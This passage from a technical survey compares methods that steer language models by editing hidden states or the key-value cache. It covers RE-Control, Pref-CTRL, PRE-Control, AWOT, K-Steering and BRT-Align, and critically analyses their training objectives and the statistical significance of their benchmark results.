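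The network has three layers for Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, and two for Falcon-7B, each with a width of 4,096. The three-layer version has roughly 34 million parameters, far more than the 5,125 in PPLM's sentiment classifier but only about half a percent as many as Vicuna itself. Kong and colleagues trained the network for 100 passes over the data. In principle V needs the whole state, including the cache, but they got good results with the pre-logit state alone.

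The data seldom contain two responses to the same prompt, so much of what V learns may be about prompts. For example, a question about burglary tends to lead to a low reward whatever the model writes. Learning this makes V more accurate but doesn't help steering, because no perturbation can change the question. Gu and colleagues' warning about gradients also applies here, because V learns only from states that the unmodified model produced, whereas their critic learned from states with noise added.

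### Steering with the value function

At each token, RE-Control repeats the update u ← u + α ∇V(o + u). On HH-RLHF, Kong and colleagues used 30 updates with α = 0.5 for Vicuna-7B and 200 updates with α = 0.2 for Falcon-7B. PPLM rescales its classifier gradients to a fixed length, but RE-Control uses the raw gradient, so its updates are larger where V is steep.

They chose the step size and number of steps that gave the highest sum of average reward, diversity and coherence on 1,000 held-out prompts. Diversity falls when a response repeats sequences of words, and coherence measures how similar the response is to the prompt in meaning. Diversity lies between 0 and 1 and coherence is at most 1, while rewards differ by whole points between settings and models. The sum therefore depends mostly on reward until the text breaks down, which happens when there are too many steps or the steps are too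 large.

### One step of policy iteration

In control theory, a policy is a rule that chooses a control signal for each state. Policy iteration moves toward the best policy by alternating between two operations. Policy evaluation computes the value function of the current policy. Policy improvement then changes the policy to choose, in every state, the control signal that leads to the highest expected value.

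Kong and colleagues go through this cycle once. Their initial policy is u = 0 in every state, so V describes the unmodified model. They then steer with V and never retrain it on steered text. They say that stopping after one round keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and they leave further rounds to future work.

A value function for the unsteered model can still improve a steered one. The final reward minus the value at the prompt equals the sum of the changes in V from token to token. By the Bellman equation, each change averages zero without steering. If steering makes each change positive on average, the expected final reward rises. In the example, suppose steering changes the probability of "Sure" from 60% to 30% and that of "Sorry" from 40% to 70%. The expected value after the first word rises from 4 to 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.5, and the expected final reward keeps this gain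 of 1.5 even if the program stops steering at that point.

But the program continues to steer, and V doesn't account for this, so it undervalues openings that later steering could repair. Later steering might turn a reply that begins with "Sure" into a safe one, such as "Sure, but first you should know that this is illegal", and raise the average reward of such replies from 2 to 4. V would still assign them 2, so the guide would push away from "Sure" harder than necessary.

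The steered model also writes text that the unsteered model would rarely write, and V's predictions for such text may be poor. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a related mismatch in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They prove that the average sensitivity of the token probabilities to a perturbation differs between steered and unsteered text by at most a constant times the summed lengths of all earlier perturbations. If value functions behave similarly, V is most reliable early in a response and when the perturbations are small.

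RE-Control also departs from the textbook improvement step, which would choose u by the expected value of the next state, after the token, whereas RE-Control raises V at the current state plus u. The two agree if V is accurate at edited states, but the training data contain no edited states. For example, if V is high in the middle of polite refusals, the gradient may move o toward a state typical of refusals, and W will then favour tokens that often occur in them. This may well improve the response, but V was not trained on data that would show whether it does.

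### Results on HH-RLHF

Kong and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens. GPT-4 scored each response and the dataset's preferred response, presented in random order, from 1 to 10. It was instructed to consider helpfulness, harmlessness and level of detail, among other things, and to ignore cut-off endings. The average reward comes from the same LLaMA-7B reward model whose scores were used to train V.

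The comparison included two kinds of guided decoding. One adds the reward model's score for the partial response to the probabilities of candidate tokens. The other, prefix-scored decoding, is based on Mudgal and colleagues' method and adds a value function's prediction instead. For prompting, Kong and colleagues put a short description of a helpful, detailed and polite assistant before the conversation.

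| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B win rate (%) | Vicuna-7B reward | Falcon-7B win rate (%) | Falcon-7B reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.6 | 5.894 | 42.3 | 3.439 |
| Prompting | 66.0 | 5.913 | 52.3 | 4.010 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3 | 5.907 | 52.6 | 3.449 |
| Decoding with the reward model | 72.3 | 5.458 | – | – |
| Prefix-scored decoding | 74.6 | 6.105 | 49.6 | 4.397 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 6.214 | 58.0 | 3.512 |
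| Prefix-scored decoding + prompting | 74.3 | 6.120 | 51.6 | 3.619 |
| RE-Control + prompting | 80.3 | 6.267 | 62.6 | 4.083 |

GPT-4 judged responses to 300 prompts, so a win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9. If the samples are independent, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of 3.5 to 4 points, so a gap of less than 7 or 8 points could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably a little smaller, because the methods answered the same prompts.

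On Vicuna-7B, RE-Control's leads over the unmodified model (18.0 points), the fixed vector (11.3) and prompting (9.6) are too large to attribute to chance, but its 1.0-point lead over prefix-scored decoding could be chance. The combination of RE-Control and prompting scored 14.3 points higher than prompting alone, which is also too large to attribute to chance, and 4.7 points higher than RE-Control alone, which could be chance. On Falcon-7B, RE-Control's lead over the unmodified model (15.7 points) is clear, and its lead over prefix-scored decoding (8.4) is borderline. Its leads over prompting (5.7) and the fixed vector (5.4) are too small to rule out chance on their own.

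RE-Control and prefix-scored decoding nearly tied on Vicuna-7B. Kong and colleagues used RE-Control's value function for both, so the methods differ only in how they use its predictions. Prefix-scored decoding rescores ten candidate tokens, while RE-Control follows the gradient to edit the hidden state. The gain in quality on Vicuna-7B therefore seems to come from the value function and not from editing the hidden state. Prefix-scored decoding was also at a disadvantage, because it ran with default settings while Kong and colleagues tuned RE-Control's. The main drawback of prefix-scored decoding in their test was speed.

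Decoding with the reward model lowered the average reward from the unmodified model's 5.894 to 5.458, even though the method chose tokens by the reward model's scores. This drop would be expected if those scores are unreliable for partial responses, as Rashid and colleagues argue. GPT-4 nevertheless preferred the method's responses to the reference 72.3% of the time.

Reward and win rate also rank the methods differently on Falcon-7B. Prompting alone earned a higher reward than RE-Control alone (4.010 against 3.512), but RE-Control had the higher win rate. Prefix-scored decoding earned the highest reward, 4.397, and had a lower win rate than either. In their preprint, Kong and colleagues suggest that it over-optimised the reward, and its diversity did fall from 0.705 to 0.648. But that doesn't explain why RE-Control's own win rate rose by 15.7 points when the reward it was designed to raise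 rose by only 0.073.

Longer responses may explain part of the gain. The judge had instructions to consider the level of detail, and several of the published examples differ mainly in length. When a user asked how to wreck a car and claim the insurance, unmodified Vicuna wrote "It is not" and stopped. RE-Control wrote a paragraph explaining that this is fraud and what to do after a real accident. That is a better answer, but in another example both versions refuse to help a user hide a gun, and RE-Control's refusal is just longer. A comparison at equal length would show how much of the gain is due to better content.

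### Results on SHP

Kong and colleagues ran the same comparison on SHP with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B. They took 50 steps of size 1.0 with Vicuna-7B and 30 with Llama-3-8B.

| SHP | Vicuna-7B win rate (%) | Vicuna-7B reward | Llama-3-8B win rate (%) | Llama-3-8B reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 40.3 | −5.68 | 56.3 | −4.64 |
| Prompting | 56.6 | −4.83 | 59.6 | −4.45 |
| Fixed vector | 49.3 | −5.65 | 57.0 | −4.49 |
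| Prefix-scored decoding | 41.0 | −5.62 | 64.0 | −4.41 |
| RE-Control | 58.0 | −5.38 | 71.0 | −4.39 |
| RE-Control + prompting | 63.6 | −4.63 | 77.0 | −4.14 |

RE-Control again did clearly better than the unmodified models, by 17.7 and 14.7 points. On Vicuna-7B, its win rate was about the same as with prompting, and its reward was lower. On Llama-3-8B, prompting helped little and RE-Control helped much more. Prefix-scored decoding had almost no effect on Vicuna-7B, although it used the same value function as RE-Control. The gradient may make better use of V, or the default weight on V's predictions may have been too small for this reward model.

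### The fixed-vector comparison

RE-Control beat the fixed vector in all four combinations of model and dataset. Kong and colleagues report relative increases of 17.6%, 10.2%, 17.6% and 24.6%, which correspond to 11.3, 5.4, 8.7 and 14.0 percentage points. The average gain is about 10 points. With 300 judged prompts per combination, the standard error of that average would be about 2 points, so the overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

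Kong and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause because the two guides also differ in other ways. V is nonlinear and was trained on hidden states throughout the responses, whereas the linear model behind the fixed vector was trained only on hidden states from just after the prompt, before the response begins. The linear model's weights point from prompts that tend to get low rewards toward prompts that tend to get high ones, which may not be a useful direction in the middle of a response.

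A fairer fixed vector would be the gradient of V averaged over many states, added at every token with a tuned strength. If RE-Control still won by 10 points, the advantage would have to come from recomputing the perturbation. Training a linear guide on states throughout the responses would separate the effect of the training data from the effect of nonlinearity.

### Fine-tuning, and a repeat with newer judges

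Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control with fine-tuning by LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, RE-Control had the highest average reward, 6.214, and the highest win rate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the model by reinforcement learning against the reward model, averaged 6.089. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on preference pairs without a reward model, averaged 6.048.

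Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, repeated the comparison with DPO using RE-Control's official code and got the opposite result. They tested Vicuna-7B and Hermes 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,000 prompts from each dataset, with three language models as judges. DPO had the higher win rate in 11 of the 12 combinations. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, it led by 3.2, 3.6 and 7.9 points with the three judges. The experiment differed from the original in that it used UltraRM as the reward model for both datasets and took 100 steps per token. The result suggests that RE-Control's advantage over fine-tuning depends on the setup. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, measured much lower rewards for RE-Control than for best-of-N.

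The repeat also shows how much a win rate depends on the judge. The same RE-Control responses from Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF beat the reference 81.9% of the time when judged by Llama-3.3-70B, 85.4% when judged by a DeepSeek model and 73.3% when judged by GPT-5.1. This 12-point spread is larger than most of the gaps between methods in the original tables. It matters less when a single judge scores every method, since a lenient judge raises all of their win rates.

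### Prompts unlike the training data

To test whether a value function works on prompts unlike those it was trained on, Kong and colleagues applied the one trained on HH-RLHF to HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions. They added the prompt to every method, and they used only GPT-4 as the judge because they did not expect the reward model to be accurate on unfamiliar questions. GPT-4 compared each response with the unmodified model's, and RE-Control had the highest win rate on both Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B.

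The HarmfulQA questions were new to V, but HH-RLHF also contains many attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so V had already learned from many states in which a refusal earned a high reward. HarmfulQA contains no harmless questions, so a guide that pushed every response toward refusal would do well on it despite being useless in practice. Testing on a matching set of harmless questions would reveal this problem.

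Ashrafi and colleagues tested RE-Control's value functions on two other datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers 19 categories of harm, the value function trained on HH-RLHF had win rates of 78% and 65% with two judges. The one trained on SHP did better, with 81% and 73%, even though SHP consists of ordinary Reddit questions. Similarity between training and test prompts therefore doesn't reliably predict which value function will work better. On Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses from various language models, the value function trained on HH-RLHF won only 31% and 34% of comparisons. The preferred responses in Nectar are probably harder to beat, and without the unmodified model's win rate, we can't tell whether steering raised or lowered it.

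## Guides trained for preferences, exact targets, several attributes and safety

RE-Control trains its guide to predict the average reward of the finished response, and the guide's gradient always points toward a higher prediction. Later methods keep much of the loop but train the guide on something else, such as which of two responses people prefer, how strongly a response shows several traits at once, or how offensive it will be at its worst. This changes which way the guide pushes the hidden state and when it stops.

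### Learning from pairs of responses

HH-RLHF and SHP consist of pairs of responses, but RE-Control takes only the prompts from them and trains its value function on the language model's own responses. Ashrafi and colleagues argue that this ignores the comparisons people made. Their method, Pref-CTRL, also runs the frozen model over both responses in each pair, and adds two terms to RE-Control's squared-error loss:

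L_margin = −log σ(V(s_pref) − V(s_rej))

L_reg = (V(s_gen) − V(s_pref))²

Here s_pref and s_rej are the states at the end of the preferred and rejected responses, s_gen is the state at the end of the model's own response, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The margin term is small when V scores the preferred response well above the rejected one. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher and 0.02 when it scores 4 higher. The term never reaches zero, so training can always lower it a little by widening the gap. The regulariser, L_reg, limits this widening by keeping the preferred response's score close to the score of the model's own response. The squared-error term keeps the latter score close to the reward model's score.

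Both terms use only the ends of responses. Steering happens mid-response, and the terms can affect V there only because one network makes all the predictions.

At test time, Pref-CTRL uses RE-Control's update with the same settings, so any difference in the results comes from V. The table gives win rates from the Llama, DeepSeek and GPT judges, in that order.

| Win rate (%) | RE-Control | Margin term only | Both terms |
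|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 | 72.2 / 67.6 / 50.2 | 73.5 / 70.0 / 53.7 |
| SHP, Hermes 3 | 79.8 / 74.8 / 60.9 | 80.0 / 77.5 / 59.9 | 80.4 / 76.4 / 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 | 80.7 / 82.5 / 72.4 | 82.9 / 85.6 / 74.6 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes 3 | 85.5 / 84.0 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 83.7 / 73.2 | 85.7 / 84.3 / 73.6 |

The largest gain, on SHP with Vicuna-7B, was 6.7 points according to the Llama judge but only 0.2 according to the GPT judge, though both judged the same responses. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of up to about 2 points, and ten of the twelve gains are 1.6 points or less. Ashrafi and colleagues mark eleven of the twelve as statistically significant, including the 0.2-point gain, but that is a difference of only two responses in 1,000, so its significance is doubtful. Still, all twelve differences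 favour Pref-CTRL, and the average reward also rose in all four combinations of dataset and model. The new loss probably helps by about a point.

Neither term was reliable alone. With only the margin term, Vicuna-7B's win rates on HH-RLHF fell with all three judges, even though its average reward rose slightly. Ashrafi and colleagues attribute such drops to over-optimisation. The regulariser alone brought no overall gain. On SHP with Vicuna-7B, it lowered the average reward from −2.65 to −2.88. This makes sense because, without the margin term, the regulariser only pulls scores together and gives V no new information about which response is better.

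The gains carried over to datasets that V had not been trained on. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Pref-CTRL's win rates were 2 points above RE-Control's with both judges, whether V had been trained on SHP or HH-RLHF. On Nectar, the win rates rose from 30.7% to 32.3% and from 33.7% to 35.7%. The Nectar figures are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, where 2 points would be six responses.

RE-Control and Pref-CTRL differ more in some of the published examples than in these numbers. When a mechanic asked for more ways to overcharge customers, RE-Control produced a suggestion to sell a new transmission to someone who needed an oil change. Pref-CTRL produced a refusal and a list of honest ways to earn more.

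### Steering to a chosen score

Sometimes the highest score isn't what the user wants. Someone may want a moderately detailed answer, and a guide that always pushes upward will overshoot. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, therefore minimise the squared distance between the predicted score and a target τ. Their method, PRE-Control, updates the last layer's hidden state by

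h ← h − α ∇(V(h) − τ)²

The chain rule turns this into

h ← h + 2α (τ − V(h)) ∇V(h)

The factor τ − V(h) determines the direction of the update. Suppose the target is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If V predicts 0.4, the factor is +0.2 and the update follows the gradient upward. If V predicts 0.9, the factor is −0.3 and the update follows it downward. If V predicts 0.6, the factor is zero and the state does not change. RE-Control would push upward in all three cases.

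The updates also shrink as the prediction approaches the target. Where V is roughly linear, each update multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − 2α‖∇V‖². If 2α‖∇V‖² is 0.25, a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.15 and then to about 0.11. If 2α‖∇V‖² is between 1 and 2, each update overshoots but the gap still shrinks, and above 2 the gap grows. The program stops updating once the prediction has stayed within 0.0001 of the target for a set number of updates. It repeats this process at every token, so if the response later drifts above the target, the guide pushes it back down.

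When there are several attributes, V predicts a score for each, and the program minimises the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their targets. The gradients for different attributes can conflict. If every change that makes a response more helpful also makes it longer, the gradients for helpfulness and brevity may cancel before either score reaches its target.

Zhang and colleagues also changed how V learns. In RE-Control's training, the final reward works its way back one token at a time. PRE-Control uses a method called TD(λ), whose training target is a weighted average of all the later predictions and the final reward r:

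Gₜ = (1 − λ) Σₙ λⁿ⁻¹ V(sₜ₊ₙ) + λ^(T−t−1) r

T is the length of the response. With λ = 0.9, each prediction has 0.9 times the weight of the one a token earlier, so information about the reward moves back about ten tokens at a time. Ten tokens before the end, the true reward makes up 39% of the target.

The main test used two datasets, each with five attributes scored from 0 to 4. HelpSteer2 covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, while Code-UltraFeedback covers attributes of programming answers, such as style and readability. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. Zhang and colleagues dropped prompts whose unsteered response already had the target scores, and counted how often the steered response matched all five targets. MAT-Steer, one of the methods they compared, learns a steering vector for each attribute and keeps the vectors from interfering with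 one another.

| Exact matches, Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Prompting | Fixed vector | RE-Control | MAT-Steer | PRE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, target 4-4-4-2-2 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| HelpSteer2, target 3-3-3-2-2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Code, target 3-3-3-3-3 | 6.8 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| Code, target 2-2-2-2-2 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 30.7 |

PRE-Control had the highest success rate in every row, but it missed the exact target most of the time. These targets are common combinations of scores, and for the less common 2-3-3-2-3 on code, it succeeded 2.8% of the time.

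RE-Control doesn't aim at a target, so its results give an idea of how often a response hits one by accident. PRE-Control leads RE-Control by 2.6 points on the first HelpSteer2 target. The test set has 519 prompts before any are dropped, so the standard error of this difference is at least 1.5 points, and the lead could be chance. The average distance from the target, summed over the five attributes, also barely fell, from 2.19 to 2.16. On the last code target, PRE-Control has a much larger lead of 24 points, and the average distance fell from 2.95 to 1.95.

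ArmoRM supplied both V's training scores and the final scores, so the experiment measures control over ArmoRM's scores. A person might not notice the difference between a 3 and a 4. In one published example, the unsteered model used a long bulleted list and a summary to explain a sentence about backup power in a data centre, and scored 4-4-4-3-3. Steered toward 3-3-3-2-2, it wrote two sentences. The shorter answer is arguably better, although the target specified lower helpfulness and correctness as well as less detail.

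Targets also help map a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues generated responses, kept those that no other response beat on both coherence and complexity, and then steered toward points midway between neighbouring ones. This produced 69 unbeaten responses, compared with 45 from sampling over a grid of settings and 29 from the unsteered model.

### A difference between word scores

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Your Model's Value Distinction*, use a guide that needs no training. They first compared models before and after alignment, or training a model to behave as people want. At each token they summed the logits of seven positive words, such as "great", and subtracted those of seven negative words. The difference was much larger throughout the text for a GPT-2 model trained to write favourable film reviews than for the original model, even though the trained model rarely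 wrote any of the seven positive words. For LLaMA2-7B, the difference was clearly larger in the chat version than in the base version only when a system prompt told the chat version to be positive.

Their method, Anchor Words Tuning (AWOT), makes this difference the guide's score:

φ(h) = mean of e₊ · h − mean of e₋ · h

Each e₊ is a positive word's row in the output matrix W, and each e₋ is a negative word's row, so e · h is the word's logit. The program raises φ by gradient ascent on the last layer's state, with an optional penalty on the squared length of the change to that state.

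The gradient of φ is d = mean(e₊) − mean(e₋), which doesn't contain h, so every update pushes the state in the same direction. On HH-RLHF, Yang and colleagues took 60 updates with α = 0.5, which without the penalty would move the state by 30d at every token. The penalty depends only on how far the state has already moved, so it would shorten the move by the same amount at every token. By these equations, AWOT is a fixed steering vector, and a single addition would replace all 60 updates. Since W then multiplies the state, the method also amounts to adding a fixed bonus to each vocabulary token's logit.

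With a word list, PPLM's push is strongest for whichever listed word is already most likely, so it changes with the context. AWOT instead pushes equally for every word on its list, and it also raises the scores of other words whose rows in W point in a similar direction.

For film reviews, Yang and colleagues picked nine positive and nine negative words by hand. They measured success as the log-odds that a separate classifier judged a review positive. For LLaMA2-7B, the log-odds rose from 1.86 to 4.21, or from a probability of about 87% to 98.5%. Using a system prompt to request positive text gave 3.97. Sentiment is an easy test for this guide because words like "awesome" raise a sentiment classifier's score.

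Helpfulness and harmlessness have no obvious word lists, so Yang and colleagues chose the words automatically. They compared token probabilities in LLaMA2-7B-chat with those in the base model, then took the ten tokens with the highest relative probability from the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and the ten with the lowest from the rejected responses. They then steered the base models.

| HH-RLHF | LLaMA2-7B reward | LLaMA2-7B win rate (%) | LLaMA2-13B reward | LLaMA2-13B win rate (%) |
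|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.48 | 16 | 2.52 | 18 |
| Safety prompt | 2.58 | 16.5 | 2.54 | 18 |
| AWOT | 2.84 | 30 | 3.07 | 36 |
| Chat version | 4.19 | 46 | 4.43 | 51 |

GPT-4o judged 200 responses per method, enough to rule out chance as the cause of gains of 14 and 18 points. AWOT closed about half of the win-rate gap between the base and chat versions, but less of the reward gap. Human ratings of fluency fell slightly in the film-review test, from 3.18 to 2.99 out of 5.

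The 7B experiment has limited practical value, because anyone with LLaMA2-7B-chat to choose the words could use that model instead. The 13B experiment is more interesting because it uses a small aligned model to help steer a larger one. AWOT's gains show that a fixed push in a well-chosen direction can work well, which makes it more plausible that the fixed vector in RE-Control's tests did worse partly because its direction was poor.

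### One classifier for several attributes

Fixed vectors are awkward when a user wants two attributes at once, such as an expert tone and a cautious one. The usual approach is to add the vectors, which assumes that their effects add up too. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, instead train one nonlinear classifier to recognise all the attributes from the hidden state. Their method is called K-Steering, where K is the number of attributes. The user names the attributes to promote and those to avoid, and the program builds a loss L that falls as the classifier's logits for the first group rise and increases with those for the second. In the notation of *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which uses K-Steering as a baseline, the update is

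h ← h − α ∇L(c(h))

where c is the classifier. The user can choose a different combination without retraining, but adding a new attribute means training the classifier again, as *ORBIT* (2026) objects.

A small example shows why the direction now depends on the state. Suppose the state has only two numbers, and an attribute such as "emphatic" is present when they differ greatly, with h₁ high for strong praise and h₂ high for strong blame. A network with two hidden units can compute the score

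g(h) = max(0, h₁ − h₂) + max(0, h₂ − h₁)

At the state (3, 1), only the first unit is active, and the gradient is (1, −1). At (1, 3), only the second is active, and the gradient is (−1, 1). The guide therefore strengthens praise in the first text and blame in the second. No fixed vector raises the score at both states. For example, (1, −1) raises it at the first and lowers it at the second. In a larger network, the gradient is also a sum over the active units, which depend on the state. A linear score has no units to switch on or off, so its gradient is the same at every state.

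Abdullaev and Pham (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, arrive at the same contrast without a classifier. They compute the push from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. With a linear kernel, the push is a fixed vector, the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples. With richer kernels, the push depends on where the current activation lies relative to the examples.

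Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on two datasets they had built, one of conversational tones and one of debate styles, with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly compared it with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a fixed vector. They first measured how much each method raised the probabilities given by a classifier on the last layer. For a single tone, K-Steering raised them by 0.37 on Olmo-2-7B and 0.46 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.11 and 0.24 for CAA. For three tones, the increases were at most 0.09 for K-Steering and 0.04 for CAA. CAA did better in one case, two tones on Mistral-7B, with an increase of 0.12 compared with 0.09 for K-Steering.

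Classifier scores may be biased towards a method that follows another classifier's gradient, so scores from a language-model judge are more informative. The judge scored both methods on combinations where their classifier scores had differed most. K-Steering scored higher in 10 of 15 comparisons, averaging 0.30 against 0.26 for CAA. Its lead was largest for single attributes, at 0.35 against 0.27. With three attributes at once, the averages were nearly equal and CAA scored higher in three of the five comparisons. If K-Steering's advantage came from combining attributes better, one would expect its lead to grow with the number of attributes. The advantage may instead come from a classifier giving a better direction for each attribute.

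When Oozeer and colleagues applied K-Steering and CAA at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B and tuned their strength, scores reached about 0.8 on most of six combinations of debate styles, and neither method was clearly better. K-Steering did less harm to general knowledge. It left average accuracy on 171 multiple-choice exam questions unchanged, whereas CAA lowered it by up to 4.5 points. The unchanged accuracy could also mean that K-Steering was too weak to affect the answers to such questions.

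### Predicting the worst moment

An average reward suits helpfulness better than safety, because an otherwise good response can contain one harmful sentence. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, borrow reachability analysis, which engineers use for cars and aircraft. It works backward from a set of failures to find the states that lead to them.

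Their training signal is a classifier of offensive language. If it gives the text so far a probability c of being offensive, the safety margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c, which is negative for offensive text. The value of a state is the lowest margin from that point to the end of the response. If the margins at four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, the value at the first token is −0.2, whereas a guide that predicts the final margin should give 0.3. The network learns the value through a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

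V(zₜ) = (1 − γ) ℓ(zₜ) + γ min(ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁))

Here z is the hidden state at layer 20 and γ is 0.99, so the value is almost exactly the smaller of the current margin and the next state's value. Karnik and Bansal also trained a simpler version to predict only the final margin. The two versions often agree, because the classifier scores the whole text so far and an insult usually still affects the final margin.

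BRT-Align leaves the state alone as long as V is above a threshold. Otherwise, it draws random perturbations up to a length R and uses the one that gives the highest V. It doesn't compute a gradient, although the same threshold could control a gradient method.

The value functions predicted unsafe responses well. On Llama2-7B, the worst-moment version flagged 98% of the responses that turned out unsafe and correctly passed 75% of the safe ones. The final-margin version had rates of 96% and 84%. The worst-moment version flagged unsafe responses 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. A value function trained with RE-Control's method on the same safety margin flagged essentially no unsafe responses. The final-margin version predicts the same quantity and did well, so RE-Control's version probably failed because of how it was trained, with each prediction trained to match the next token's.

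To test steering, Karnik and Bansal used prompts that the unsteered model had answered unsafely, and measured how many responses became safe. They also measured coherence, as Kong and colleagues had.

| Model | RE-Control, safe (%) | Final margin, safe (%) | Worst moment, safe (%) | RE-Control, coherence | Worst moment, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33.4 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 0.564 | 0.466 |
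| Llama2-7B | 48.4 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 0.602 | 0.523 |
| Ministral-8B | 38.0 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 0.558 | 0.416 |
| Falcon-7B | 16.9 | 28.6 | 54.0 | 0.596 | 0.564 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.4 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 0.528 | 0.487 |

Both versions of BRT-Align made more responses safe than RE-Control did on every model. Predicting the worst moment made a large difference only on Falcon-7B. The improvement is smaller over all prompts, since most of them get a safe response anyway. The share of safe responses rose from 90.1% to 95.9% on Llama2-7B and from 98.1% to 98.3% on gpt-oss-20b.

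The edits can be very large. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it has to be long to change V much. For Qwen2-1.5B, Karnik and Bansal chose a maximum length of 100, although the longest hidden state at that layer has length 80. Such an edit can overwrite the state instead of adjusting it, which may explain the loss of coherence. In one example, Llama2-7B without steering continued "Regardless of your current feelings, how would" with a question about a child who had been raped. With steering, it asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

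That response counts as safe because the offensive-language classifier, which also provided the training signal, does not flag it. Any large perturbation would probably make some unsafe responses safe too. A test that applied the first random perturbation drawn, instead of using V to choose one, would show how much of the improvement comes from the guide.

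## Which state is edited, and how far the edit reaches

PPLM edits the key-value cache, BRT-Align edits the hidden state at a middle layer, and RE-Control, Pref-CTRL and PRE-Control edit the pre-logit state. The choice determines how much of the model's later computation the edit affects.

| Edited state | What depends on it at the current token | How it reaches later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache | Attention in the edited layers, and everything above them | Edited entries stay in the cache, and new entries depend on them |
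| Middle layer | All the layers above | Those layers' keys and values go into the cache |
| Pre-logit state | Only the token probabilities | Only through the token drawn |

### The key-value cache

Dathathri and colleagues edit the cache because later predictions depend on earlier text only through it. After the updates, they run the model on the latest token with the edited cache:

õₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁ = LM(xₜ, Hₜ + ΔHₜ)

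The output õₜ₊₁ gives the steered distribution for the next token, and Hₜ₊₁ is the cache for the following step. This cache contains the edited keys and values of the earlier tokens and new ones for xₜ. In every layer after the first, the new ones also differ from the unsteered model's, because the model computes them from hidden states that have already attended to the edited cache. (First-layer keys and values depend only on the token and its position.) The edit would therefore influence later tokens even if the program restored the earlier tokens' original entries after every step.

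Uber AI's program doesn't undo the shifts it makes to the cache, so they add up. The sentiment settings limit the shift in one layer's cache to 0.3 per token, so the cache could move by 15 over 50 tokens if every shift pointed the same way.

The program also edits different entries from those the paper describes. For word lists, Dathathri and colleagues describe a window of the most recent tokens. In the code, the mask for this window has its ones at the start of the sequence, so it selects the oldest entries. Once the text is longer than the window, the program keeps editing the first five tokens, which usually include the prompt.

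*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) edits the cache only once, after the model has processed the prompt. The method adds fixed vectors to the keys and values of one prompt token in every layer. These vectors come from comparing examples with and without step-by-step reasoning. The paper tests six models of 0.36 to 8 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the edit raised accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.3 points on average. It also outperformed adding a vector to a hidden state during generation in 19 of the 24. The gains are small, but they suggest that one edit to the cache can influence a whole answer.

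Belitsky and colleagues argue that such an edit is stable because the model never transforms cached entries again, so the effect can't compound. This seems too strong, since an edited value in one layer changes the next token's state in the layer above, and the edited values there change it further. The argument also doesn't apply to PPLM, because PPLM edits the cache again at every token.

Editing every layer may also be unnecessary. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports adding vectors to the cached values but not the keys. Editing only the middle third of the layers had the full effect on a Qwen model and 92% of it on a Llama model. If the same holds for gradient edits, PPLM could leave most layers unedited.

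### A middle layer

An edit after a middle layer changes the input to every layer above it. Those layers compute their keys and values from the edited state, and later tokens attend to the results. The keys and values of the layers below the edit don't change, so a higher edit changes less of the cache. In a model with 32 layers, an edit after layer 20 affects the keys and values of 12 layers, and an edit after the last layer affects none.

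If the program adds a push at every token, each new push combines with the effects of earlier ones in the cache. Belitsky and colleagues warn that small changes can compound into "oversteering". *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests several steering methods in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, keeping the cache between turns. With CAA, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the chosen concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck in repetition loops. With a system prompt instead of steering, it fell from 91% to 71%.

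Besides the cached edits, the text of the steered replies may also contribute to CAA's decline, because it remains in the conversation and models tend to continue repetition in their context. Recomputing the cache from the text with the unmodified model before each turn would separate the two causes.

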